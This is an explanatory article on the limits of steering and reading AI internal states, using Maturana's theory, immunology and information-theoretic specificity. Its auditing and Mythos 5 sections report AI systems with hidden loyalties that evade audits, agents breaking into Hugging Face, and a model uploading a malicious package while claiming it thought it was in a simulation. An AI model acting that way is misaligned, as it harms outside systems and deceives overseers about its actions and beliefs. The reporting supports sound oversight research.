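# Limits on directly steering or reading the internal states of artificial agents

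## Inputs, weights and internal states: what steering and reading mean

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, usually over many steps. Most capable agents today run on an artificial neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers that no programmer chose individually. People try to control these agents by instructing them, training them or altering their inner workings, and they also try to find out what is happening inside them. Both efforts run into limits, some of which follow from mathematics, some of which show up only in experiments, and some of which turn out to be disagreements about words.

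The steering question is whether anything outside a system can by itself determine what the system represents or does. The reading question is whether an observer can tell what state a system is in without supplying part of the interpretation. The biologist Humberto Maturana addressed the steering question in 1978, arguing that an outside event only triggers a change and that the system's own makeup specifies which change follows. Neural networks are an unusually good test case for that claim because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can observe and intervene on their internal states in a way they can't with a brain's.

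### A network as a function

A neural network takes an input *x*, a list of numbers that may encode a sentence or an image, and computes an output *y*. On the way it computes many intermediate numbers, the activations *h*. These depend on the input and on a separate list of numbers, the weights *w*:

h = F(x; w)

The semicolon separates the values that change with every use from those that stay fixed. *F* stands for the architecture, the plan for which numbers the program multiplies, adds and passes on. The last stage computes *y* from *h*, again using weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes this structure as layers of simple processing units, loosely modeled on neurons, with a weight that sets the strength of each connection.

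The weights come from training. Developers run the network on examples and score its errors with a single number, the loss. An algorithm then works out which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where ∇L lists how steeply the loss *L* changes with each weight and η sets the size of the step. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) puts the number of weights in modern models at between a billion and a trillion. Developers freeze the weights when training ends.

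A network's *structure* is its architecture and weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. Its *internal state* is the set of activations it computes while processing a particular input, so it changes with the input.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for showing laypeople the inside of such models. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers.

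Each layer takes the current vector at a position, computes a contribution and adds it to that vector. The vector is the sum of the original token's encoding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Attention, one component of each layer, moves information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the top layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.

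Each run of the network yields one new token. The program picks the token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation. In an example from Amo Alonso and Pavone, a user asks for a flight to Boston, and the model takes eleven runs to reply by asking whether morning or afternoon would suit. The weights stay the same throughout while the text grows, and each run uses only the weights and the text so far. An agent adds an outer loop, in which the model's output may be a command to search the web or run some code, and the result is added to the text for the next round.

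### What "determine" can mean

Suppose a network has a single unit. It multiplies the input by one weight and replaces any negative result with zero, a rule called ReLU that the original transformer, the forerunner of today's language models, also used. Network A has the weight 2 and network B the weight −2. Both receive the input 1. In A the product is 2, and the internal value is 2. In B the product is −2, which the unit cuts to 0. A few more inputs give this:

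| Input | Internal value in A (weight 2) | Internal value in B (weight −2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

Whether the input 1 "determined" these values depends on what the word means.

It may mean that the input *makes a difference*, so that the state would have been different with another input. Replacing 1 with 3 changes the state in A but not in B, while replacing 1 with −1 changes it in both. Anyone claiming that an input makes a difference must therefore always say which other input they are comparing it with.

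It may mean *fixing a state given the structure*. With the weight held at 2, an input of 1 always leads to 2, and with the weight held at −2, it always leads to 0. Likewise, a large language model's weights and input text produce only one set of activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines, even though the program may then draw the next token at random.

It may also mean *fixing a state whatever the structure*, so that every system that received the input would enter the same state. The input 1 does not do this, as the first comparison shows. The input 0 does so in these simple networks, because zero times any weight is zero. But most real units also add a constant, the bias, before the cut, so networks with different biases will generally respond differently to 0. Anyone who claims that an input fixes a state in this sense has to say which class of systems the claim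 covers.

Much of the disagreement about steering comes from confusing the last two meanings. An engineer who says that a prompt determines a model's activations is talking about one model with fixed weights, and is right. A critic who replies that the prompt determines nothing, because another network would have responded differently, is also right, but is denying a claim the engineer didn't make. The confusion can also run the other way, when someone finds a prompt that reliably produces a behavior in one model, concludes that the behavior is somehow in the prompt, and is surprised when another model responds differently.

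The same table shows why reading is hard. An observer who finds the value 2 but does not know the weight cannot tell whether A received 1 or B received −1. An observer who finds 0 and knows that the network is B learns only that the input was not negative. Neither observer can tell from the value alone what it represents, if it represents anything.

### Three ways in

Someone outside a network can change its input, train it, or edit its numbers directly. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a finished language model's computation to a path across a landscape. A prompt changes the starting point. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, reshapes the landscape. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs, deflects the path partway.

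An outsider can change a network's weights by editing or by training. An editor chooses the new number. A trainer chooses examples and a loss, and the algorithm computes the new weights from these and the weights already in place. Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Suppose a trainer wants the input 1 to produce 6 in each of the one-unit networks and uses the squared error as the loss. In A, raising the weight lowers the error, so training raises it from 2 toward 6. In B, a small change to the weight leaves the output at 0 and the error unchanged, so the algorithm has no slope to follow and the weight never changes, however often the trainer repeats the example. An editor could set the weight to 6 in either network.

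An edit to a model's weights can be described as an edit to its activations. If the weight w becomes w + d, the product wx becomes wx + dx, which is the same as leaving w unchanged and adding dx to the product. *Why Steering Works* (2026) generalizes this into one formula that represents both kinds of edit as a term added to the activation. In that formula, activation steering changes only the bias, so the added term is the same for every input, whereas the term added by a weight change depends on the input.

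The routes also differ in how much computation they take and how easily they can be undone. Ostermann and colleagues write that prompts take little computation and are easy to withdraw, but their effect can change with their phrasing or the order of their examples. Full fine-tuning is more reliable on the task it targets, but it takes a lot of computation, is hard to reverse and can damage other abilities. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can switch it off.

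### Three ways of reading

A model's outputs are the easiest thing to read. Companies and governments mostly test models by giving them tasks and scoring the results, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance on such tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. One reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Barez and colleagues note that of two models with identical behavior, one may rely on features that hold up in new situations and the other on a brittle shortcut. Testers can also miss behavior they do not know to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to favor a particular party, and audits based only on outputs failed to find the loyalty unless the auditor knew which party it served.

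Activations can hold information that does not appear in the output. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined to state a user's gender while its activations carried strong signals for "female". Researchers need a method to translate activations into a word like that. One is a probe, a small model that they train to predict a property from activations. Another is the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the top layer's vector into token probabilities and applies it to a lower layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens at layer 20 to the token "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. They caution that this shows what information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, they intervene by copying the activation into a run on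 a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

The remaining source is the system's own report, the text a model generates about why it did something or what its situation is. This text is an output like any other, except that readers take it as testimony. It is an open question whether they should. Barez and colleagues count it among the field's unproven hypotheses that a model has better access to its own internal variables than an outsider can get from its behavior.

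The usefulness of deeper access to a model depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated auditors who first saw only a model's outputs, then its raw scores, then its layers one at a time from the output inward. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups alike. Access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the response to one query as the response to another. In detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came with access to the first layer. Real auditors often get less access than that. After agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the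 main model involved.

### What a trainer or an auditor needs to know

A person who trains an AI system needs to know whether a change will determine how it behaves, and a person who audits one needs to know what they can conclude from a reading. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced both problems at once. During a cybersecurity exercise, a configuration error left the model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, although its prompt stated that it had none. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic at first reported that the model seemed to have believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on the model's own statements.

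Anthropic's researchers tried several ways to find out whether the model believed it was in a simulation. The model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated almost throughout. But when the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The original reasoning had clearly made that judgment at only 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers paused the run and asked about harm, 13% of the answers acknowledged that real harm was possible, compared with 27% when the question was labeled as a private note. They also used a tool that turns activations into English descriptions. It found a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats its results as inconclusive on their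 own. These findings don't fully answer the question, partly because there is no agreed way to define belief in terms of activations.

Steering the model was just as uneven. The researchers edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of continuations whose reasoning allowed for that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by its original route, and 22% of those continuations still looked for a simulated way to do it.

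Anthropic also rebuilt the scenario and ran other models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. As with the one-unit networks, models with different weights responded differently to the same scenario. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments account for some of the improvement, but it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in the original run.

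## The argument that no input can instruct a system

Different systems respond differently to the same input. From this, Maturana (1978) argued in *Biology of Language* that nothing outside a system ever specifies the state it ends up in. He was writing about how organisms come to use language, but he stated the argument for every system that science can study, which would include neural networks.

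### Organization, structure and triggers

Maturana starts by distinguishing a thing's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations that make the thing a member of its class, and the structure is the actual parts and relations of one particular example. All bicycles share an organization, in which a frame holds two wheels in line and the rider steers one and drives the other. Their structures differ, since one bicycle may have a steel frame and worn tires and another an aluminum frame and new ones. When a mechanic changes a tire, the structure changes but the bicycle remains a bicycle, which Maturana calls a change of state. He calls it a disintegration if the thing stops being a bicycle, as when the mechanic saws the frame in half. An outside event that triggers a change of state is a perturbation.

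Maturana counts every change of state as a change of structure, so a network's activations would belong to its structure while it runs. With neural networks, it is clearer to keep structure and internal state separate. In 1972, however, Maturana and his colleague Francisco Varela used "structure" for what they later called organization, as Bich and Arnellos (2012) point out in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*.

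In a structure-determined system, the system's own structure specifies every change, and outside events only trigger the changes. The structure also determines which events can act as triggers. Mingers (1991), in *The Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela*, illustrates this with the computer on his desk. Tapping the monitor does nothing, and pressing a key does something only if the program recognizes it. The same key can also have different effects depending on the computer's current state.

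*Cognition* (Maturana, 1978) gives a human example. A teacher asks a student to measure the height of a tower with an altimeter. The student finds the height by triangulation, using the altimeter's length. The teacher may fail the student for not knowing physics, but in Maturana's view the student made a mistake only by the teacher's standard. The student's structure at that moment turned the request into a geometry problem.

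Maturana uses what he calls structural coupling to explain how organisms can fit their surroundings so well if the surroundings specify nothing. At any moment a system can change in many ways, and the sequence of perturbations from its surroundings selects which of those changes happen. Each change can alter what the system can do next and what can perturb it. If the surroundings keep repeating themselves and the system survives, it ends up with a structure that works there.

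One of Maturana's examples is bone. The body constantly breaks down and replaces thin layers of bone, at first laying them down without regard to stress. But it preferentially reabsorbs layers that are not under stress, so the remaining layers follow the lines of stress. The bone's structure comes to match the load, even though the load never directs where the body deposits new bone. When two systems can both change in this way, each becomes part of the other's surroundings and they shape each other. Maturana thinks language grows out of this kind of coupling between organisms.

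### The argument in steps

The case against instruction fills a single paragraph of *Biology of Language*. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. In an instructive interaction, the outside entity would specify the state that the system takes on.
2. All instructable systems would therefore take on the same state under the same perturbation.
3. An observer could not tell such systems apart.
4. Observers do tell systems apart, and they can do so because the systems take on different states under what would otherwise count as identical perturbations.
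5. So the systems that observers tell apart are not instructable.
6. Science can deal only with systems whose changes scientists can describe as determined by the relations and interactions of their parts. So nothing that science studies undergoes instructive interactions.

In *Cognition*, Maturana compares a scientist studying an instructable system to King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold. Every touch of an instrument would give the system the structure that the scientist then found in it.

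Maturana concludes that describing any interaction as instruction, or as a transfer of information, is "at best, metaphorical". He also argues that an animal that learns does not acquire a representation of its environment, however natural it is for an observer to say so. He compares the nervous system to a pilot who lands in fog on instruments alone. The pilot's friends, watching from outside, see a wonderful landing and congratulate him, but he answers that he only kept certain readings on their proper path.

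### What follows from telling systems apart

Step 3 is the weakest. The one-unit networks A and B respond identically to the input 0 but differently to the input 1, so they are easy to tell apart.

Suppose someone records the same song on two blank cassette tapes, one with a red case and one with a blue case. The tapes now carry the same magnetic pattern, but anyone can still tell them apart by color. So a system can be instructable in one respect, or by one kind of input, without becoming indistinguishable from other systems. The fact that people tell systems apart implies only that some input affects them differently in some respect. Maturana needs the much stronger conclusion that no input ever fixes the state of different systems in any respect.

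A defender could answer that seeing the colors is itself an interaction, since light falls on both cases and they reflect it differently, as step 4 requires. That is true, but it shows only that light does not instruct the cases. It doesn't show whether the recording head instructs the tape.

Maturana's own text contains a better reply. He allows that a new system can replace one member of a coupled group, provided it has the same structure "with respect to the structural features involved in the coupling". He also writes that different organisms can produce the same behavior through different physiologies, and that one should expect their physiologies to match only if their original structures did. On this view, the two tapes take the same recording because they have the same magnetic coating, and the signal is still only a trigger. Adhesive tape would take no recording, and a chromium dioxide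 cassette needs different recorder settings from an iron oxide one.

This account of the tapes is consistent, but it is incompatible with Maturana's original argument. If systems can respond identically in one respect and differ in others, the fact that we can tell them apart doesn't show that no instruction took place. Maturana has to assume from the start that a system's structure specifies its response, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

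The Midas comparison has the same gap. In the legend, the king's touch turns both a twig and an apple to gold, but they keep their different shapes, so Midas could still study shape. He could also look at things before touching them. A scientist would be helpless only if every interaction with a system, including looking at it, determined the system's entire state.

### Between instructing and triggering

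Even a sound version of the argument would show only that the outside entity does not specify the result by itself. Maturana draws the much stronger conclusion that the entity merely triggers the result, but it could instead partly specify it. In network A, for example, the weight stays the same while the internal value varies with the input, so neither the weight nor the input determines the value alone.

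An ordinary trigger, such as the catch on a mousetrap, produces the same response however it is touched. In many systems, the response depends on the input. In the American Society for Cybernetics' *Texts in Cybernetic Theory* (1988), a conference workbook, the control theorist William Powers describes a motorized gun of the kind built during the Second World War. If someone pushes down on the barrel, the motor pushes back so promptly that the barrel feels immovable. An operator, however, can swing it to a new position by turning a knob with two fingers. As Maturana would expect, the structure of the control system determines what the push and the knob do. But each knob setting also puts the barrel in a different position, and calling the knob a trigger leaves that out.

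Maturana does have an answer. In *Cognition*, he writes that an outside entity "only selects" the structural change that follows. A mouse selects "shut", while an operator selects one of a great many positions of the barrel. They differ in causal specificity, which researchers can measure. This is a fair way to save the theory, but it makes the ban on the word "instruct" look much less important. If the operator can select the barrel's position that finely, it is hard to see what is wrong with saying that the operator instructs the gun.

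### Whether the claim is true of everything

In his later writing Maturana extended the claim to everything that has parts. His essay "Ontology of Observing", in the same American Society for Cybernetics workbook, argues that any change in a composite thing is a change in its parts or their relations, so the properties of the parts determine how it changes. An outside agent therefore never specifies what happens in it, whether it changes constantly, like a cell, or not, like a stone. Critics can fairly ask what such a claim rules out. Mingers, who is sympathetic, calls the point about his computer obvious.

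The best reply is that people forget obvious things. Mingers adds that we tend to lose sight of this one, and Powers offers behaviorist psychology as a large example. He argues that behaviorists spent decades looking for regular causes outside the organism, found irregular responses, and turned to statistics instead of asking what was going on inside. His history is one-sided, but it is a real mistake to treat the stimulus as the whole explanation of a response.

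Maturana also had experimental reasons to doubt that a stimulus determines what is perceived. Mingers reports that Maturana and his colleagues studied color vision in pigeons in the 1960s and could not match the activity of nerve cells to the wavelength of the light. "Ontology of Observing" describes a similar effect that anyone can try. When a white lamp and a red lamp shine on an object, it casts two shadows, and the one that receives only white light looks blue-green. The light from one spot therefore does not determine the color a person sees there, but the light from the whole scene still might, because the reddish light around the shadow is also part of the input.

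A structure-determined system can still be easy to control from outside. Mingers's computer is structure-determined, and he changes its contents every time he saves a file. He also describes an approach to family therapy whose supporters reason that nobody can impose change on a family from outside, because a family is structure-determined. They may well be right about families, but they need a further reason, such as the number of ways a family can react or how little an outsider knows about it.

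Maturana and Varela thought that living things are special because they produce their own parts, but that is a separate claim, and a therapist could not learn from it alone how much an outsider can do. Bich and Arnellos defend the wider theory against a rival reading but agree with its critics that it is too abstract. They list how organisms interact adaptively with their surroundings among the points it leaves underdeveloped.

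### A rule about explanation

A different worry about step 6 is that Maturana turns a rule about acceptable descriptions into a claim about how things work. He says that scientists can deal only with systems whose changes they can describe as determined by the parts, and concludes that such systems operate that way. If this is really a rule about descriptions, it did not come from experiments on organisms, and no such experiment could overturn it.

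Maturana accepts much of this. In "Ontology of Observing" he declines to claim anything about a reality independent of observers. *Systemic and Meta Systemic Laws*, a much later text written with Ximena Dávila, treats a structure-determined thing as something an observer has distinguished. In his view, all of science consists of statements that observers accept under agreed procedures, so calling the claim a rule is not an objection to it.

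He also gives three reasons for treating living things as structure-determined. The first two are that scientists can't otherwise explain them, and that a successful scientific explanation of cognition would itself prove the point. Both presuppose the rule. The third is the observation that changing an organism's structure changes its properties, and that similar changes have similar effects in members of the same species. This is real evidence, since it could have turned out otherwise, but it only supports the claim that structure matters, which hardly anyone denies, and gives no reason to think that inputs specify nothing.

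The rule is also too strict as a description of science. Maturana writes that chance enters scientific statements only as a computational device, for systems that nobody can observe in detail. Many physicists think the moment when a radioactive atom decays is inherently random, and they don't consider their theory less scientific for it.

The rule is sensible advice. An engineer who writes h = F(x; w) already follows it, since the formula includes the weights as well as the input. But the rule does not help the engineer predict how much a particular prompt will determine h.

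### Instruction and selection in immunology

Immunologists had argued about instruction for decades before Maturana did, and their version of the dispute could be settled. An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign substance, called an antigen. Immunologists wanted to explain how an animal comes to have a fitting antibody for almost anything that enters its body. In *Genes and Antibodies*, Lederberg (1959) contrasted two kinds of theory. In an instructive theory, the antigen conveys the instructions for making an antibody that fits it. In an elective theory, which biologists now usually call selective, the organism already has the necessary information before the antigen arrives, and the antigen only stimulates the use of that information.

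In *The Immune System*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, Cziko (1995) recounts how opinion swung from one view to the other and back. In the 1890s Paul Ehrlich proposed that white blood cells carry many ready-made receptors, and that an antigen stimulates a cell to make more of whichever receptor it binds. Then Karl Landsteiner showed that animals make antibodies even against artificial substances that their ancestors could never have met. A limited set of genes seemed unable to provide for all these antibodies. In 1930 Breinl and Haurowitz proposed instead that the antigen serves as a template that shapes the antibody to fit it. The chemist Linus Pauling developed the idea, and it remained influential for more than twenty years.

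The Danish immunologist Niels Jerne brought selection back. Jerne, in *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955), offered a theory that he called highly speculative. He supposed that an animal already has small numbers of many different antibodies, and that an antigen causes the animal to make more of the ones that happen to bind to it. Cziko lists four findings that Jerne held against the template theory:

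- Antibodies multiply too fast early in a response for each one to have needed an antigen as its template.
- A second exposure to an antigen brings a quicker response, although the body has already eliminated the templates from the first.
- Antibodies remain in the blood long after the antigen has gone.
- Antibodies from late in a response usually bind better than early ones, although the template is the same.

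The Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet developed the theory into what he called clonal selection, in which the antigen selects a cell that already carries a fitting receptor, and the cell divides into many copies of itself. It was unclear how a limited set of genes could supply so many receptors until 1976, when Susumu Tonegawa discovered that animals inherit antibody genes in fragments. Each developing cell shuffles the fragments into its own combination and adds further pieces at random. According to Cziko, this yields more than 100 million different antibody proteins.

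Jerne concluded that "instructive theories of antibody formation are wrong", and that an animal can make a specific antibody only if it has already made one like it before the antigen arrives. This needs qualifying, because after a cell starts to divide, its antibody genes mutate at a high rate, and the copies that bind better multiply more. Late antibodies therefore fit better than early ones. The antigen does not determine any of the mutations, but repeated selection for binding to it produces the best-fitting antibodies, whose structure none of the cells had at the start.

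Maturana cites the immune response as a case of selection by the environment. The example fits his picture well, but it also exposes a problem with his argument. If instructive interactions are impossible "for epistemological reasons", as he writes, immunologists could have dismissed the template theory, in which a cell molds its antibodies on antigens, in 1930 without an experiment. But the theory described an ordinary mechanism. Such a cell would have been as structure-determined as any other, because its own structure would have made the molding possible. Cells do use templates when they build proteins from the sequence of a gene. So the immunologists refuted a different kind of instruction from the one Maturana ruled out. They were asking whether a fitting structure existed before the stimulus or was shaped by it, and the answer can differ between systems.

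In his 1967 essay "Antibodies and Learning: Selection versus Instruction", Jerne extended the contrast to learning. He observed that biologists had repeatedly explained processes resembling learning first by instruction and later by selection, and he asked whether the same would happen with the brain. In his Nobel lecture, *The Generative Grammar of the Immune System* (Jerne, 1984), he drew an analogy between the immune system and language.

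Maturana's account of learning sounds much like Jerne's suggestion. He writes that experience selects among the structures open to a nervous system, and that a teacher's aim only gives this selection a direction. For Maturana this follows from the definition of a structure-determined system, so it would hold whatever neuroscientists found. Jerne's suggestion could turn out to be false, and testing it would require finding out which patterns of connection a brain contains before an experience, and whether the experience strengthens one of them or builds a new one. The comparison is easier with a neural network, because researchers can save the weights before training and examine them. However, the usual training algorithm calculates each change from the error instead of trying random variants and keeping the best, so it is not selection in Jerne's sense.

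## How much an input specifies, and whether machines are a special case

The catch on a mousetrap and the knob on a motorized gun both set off a change, but the knob determines far more about the result. Woodward (2010), in *Causation in biology*, calls this causal specificity, meaning how finely changes in a cause map onto changes in its effect. In his standard example, a radio's on/off switch determines only whether there is any sound, while the tuning dial determines which of many stations comes through.

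Developmental biologists draw a similar line, and they use the word "instructive", which Maturana wanted to ban. They call a cause permissive if it lets a process run without shaping what the process makes, and instructive if it does shape the result. Instructive causes in this sense are common. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) uses specificity to make sense of the contrast, and discusses permissive cases where the presence of one protein sets off the formation of an entire body part.

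### Counting in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the idea into a number using information theory. The theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If an effect *E* takes the value e with probability p(e), its uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

The specificity of a cause *C* for *E* is the amount by which setting *C* reduces that uncertainty:

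I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

This is the mutual information between *C* and *E*, where the hat means that someone sets *C* rather than observing it. For example, a barometer's needle gives a good deal of information about whether a storm is coming, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so its specificity for storms is zero.

Suppose a system can receive four inputs, a, b, c and d, and an experimenter picks each of them equally often. Three simple systems might respond like this:

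| Input | Copier | Threshold | Ignores its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | low | low |
| b | b | low | low |
| c | c | low | low |
| d | d | high | low |
| Specificity | 2 bits | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |

All three systems are deterministic, so the input fixes the output, and the specificity equals the entropy of the output. The copier has four equally likely outputs, so its entropy is 2 bits. The threshold gives "low" three times in four and "high" once in four, so its entropy is ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4, or about 0.81 bits. The last system always gives the same output, so its entropy is 0 bits.

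In all three systems, the structure and the input together determine the output, even in the one that gives the same output for every input. The number measures how much difference the input makes.

Specificity also depends on how often each input occurs. Griffiths and colleagues show that it is not well defined until each value of the cause has a probability. If the copier receives input a 97% of the time and each of the other inputs 1% of the time, its specificity falls from 2 bits to about 0.24, although the copier itself has not changed. If d arrives half the time, the threshold's specificity rises to 1 bit. An engineer might use the frequencies of the inputs a system actually receives, or might give every input equal probability to see what a controller could do with the system. Equal probabilities are not much use for a language model, since nearly every random string of tokens is gibberish.

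In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat points out that "specificity" covers at least two concepts and that most proposed measures capture only one. Suppose a system has eight equally likely inputs and four outputs, and each output follows from two of the inputs. Its specificity is 2 bits, the same as the copier's, but an observer who sees its output is left with two possible inputs, while the copier's output identifies the input exactly. Bourrat's measure, the variation of information, adds the uncertainty about the cause given the effect to the uncertainty about the effect given the cause. It is 0 for the copier and 1 bit for the system with paired inputs, a difference that matters to someone who wants to read the system but not to someone who only wants to steer it.

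The measure also works on real models, where one input can be fairly specific for what a model writes but hardly specific for what it does. Anthropic's edit to the Claude Mythos 5 transcript raised the share of runs whose reasoning allowed for real systems from 11% to 88%, but hardly changed the model's actions. If half of the runs contain the edit, it carries about 0.49 bits, out of a possible 1, about whether the reasoning allows for real systems, and close to 0 bits about whether the model acts.

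### When nobody knows the structure

With eight equally likely stations, the radio dial carries 3 bits of information about the sound when the radio is on and none when it is off. If the radio is on half the time, the average is 1.5 bits. Any figure for the dial therefore depends on an assumption about the rest of the radio.

An extreme case makes this clearer. Let the input *C* and the structure *S* each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the effect be E = C XOR S, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match:

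| Structure S | Input C | Effect E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A system with S = 0 copies its input, and a system with S = 1 flips it. If someone sets C to 1 without knowing S, E is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their uncertainty about E stays at 1 bit, so the input carries 0 bits. For someone who knows S, the same input removes all the uncertainty and carries 1 bit. This second figure is the conditional quantity I(Ĉ; E | S), and Simoes (2024) proposes conditional definitions for closely related causal quantities.

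The three meanings of "determine" can now be written down exactly:

- An input makes a difference in systems of known structure if I(Ĉ; E | S) is above zero.
- It fixes a state given the structure if H(E | Ĉ, S) = 0, so that nothing is left open once both are known.
- It fixes a state whatever the structure if H(E | Ĉ) = 0, so that nothing is left open even for someone who doesn't know which system they have.

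The XOR system passes the first two tests and fails the third. This is the situation Maturana had in mind, and he is right that nobody can predict the effect from the input alone. But swapping C and S leaves the table unchanged, so the structure alone also carries 0 bits about the effect, and someone who knows S still can't predict E without the input. If a score of zero means that the input does not specify the effect, then the structure doesn't specify it either, and Maturana's claim that structure specifies every change fails the same test.

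S stands for a whole way of responding, either copying the input or flipping it, and it does not fix the output until there is an input. So it would not help a defender to say that by "structure" Maturana means the system's whole way of responding rather than a single digit.

The claim that no input ever specifies a state across different structures also fails as a universal law, because how much an input specifies depends on how the structures vary. If 90% of the systems copy the input and 10% flip it, the input carries about 0.53 bits even for someone who can't tell which systems do which. If all of them copy it, the input carries the full bit. Maturana's claim still supports the need to say which systems a figure covers, and the figure can only be found by examining those systems.

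### What self-production adds

Maturana applied his claim to stones and computers as well as animals, so on his account machines are no exception. Many of his successors think machines are different, but they base this on another part of his theory. In 1972 he and Varela defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-production. Soto-Astorga and Letelier translate the original definition in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*. It describes a system of processes that produce components, which keep the processes going and make the system a distinct unit in space. In a cell, for example, enzymes drive the reactions that build the membrane and new enzymes. Without the membrane, the molecules would drift apart and the reactions would stop. Maturana and Varela called such a system an autopoietic *machine*, so they did not use "machine" to mean the opposite of a living thing.

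Operational closure is a related idea. A system is operationally closed if each of its operations arises from its other operations and leads to more of them, as activity in a nervous system leads to further nervous activity. Such a system still takes in food and energy, and outside events still disturb it. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces a family of such notions and argues that their core is circular causation, in which the things that do the work in an organism also produce one another.

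Both ideas are much stronger than structure-determination. Rubin and colleagues report that Maturana adapted the concept of a structure-determined system from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who wrote about "state-determined" systems. A thermostat is structure-determined, since its own makeup determines what it does when the room cools. But a factory made its parts, and when one breaks, the thermostat does not make a replacement.

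The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen went further and argued that no algorithm can fully capture an organism. Rubin and colleagues defend this claim, provided that a process counts as a computation only if it eventually stops. They argue that checking whether a self-producing network closes on itself in finite time amounts to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. The argument is not strong, because programmers often prove that particular programs stop. Web servers are also built never to stop, yet what they do is still computation. Rubin and colleagues call these conclusions provisional.

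### Whether a language model is closed

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the most detailed case against treating language models as autonomous agents. They start from a common idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to some goals or norms, and they derive three conditions from it. A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all of them:

- *Individuality.* The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium builds its own membrane and metabolism.
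- *Normativity.* The system's own existence sets standards for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad, because one keeps it going and the other breaks it down.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is the source of what it does, and is not just pushed around. The bacterium adjusts its own swimming.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that a language model fails the first two. People and machines outside the model keep it running, and it is unclear what counts as the model, since the candidates include the text being processed, the operations that transform the text, and the hardware underneath. Its goals come from a loss function that developers chose, and nothing it does puts its own existence at risk. They add that a model never detects a mistake unless someone prompts it to. That evidence is outdated, because reasoning models now often correct themselves partway through an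 answer, but a developer still chose the training that rewards them for it.

Their verdict on the last condition is more qualified. A bare model runs only when prompted and keeps no trace of the prompt afterward except the text. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They think a model that writes plans, stores summaries and calls tools can partly escape these limits by changing the text it will respond to next.

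Rubin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the same additions. They grant that tool use, persistent memory and learning within a conversation introduce a kind of circularity. But this loop carries information and does not produce the chips, the power supply or the training objective it depends on, whereas a cell's loops produce the enzymes that run them. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, likewise contrast organisms, which regenerate the constraints they depend on, with artifacts such as thermostats, whose function comes from a user or designer. They add that this difference alone can't separate every organism from every possible machine.

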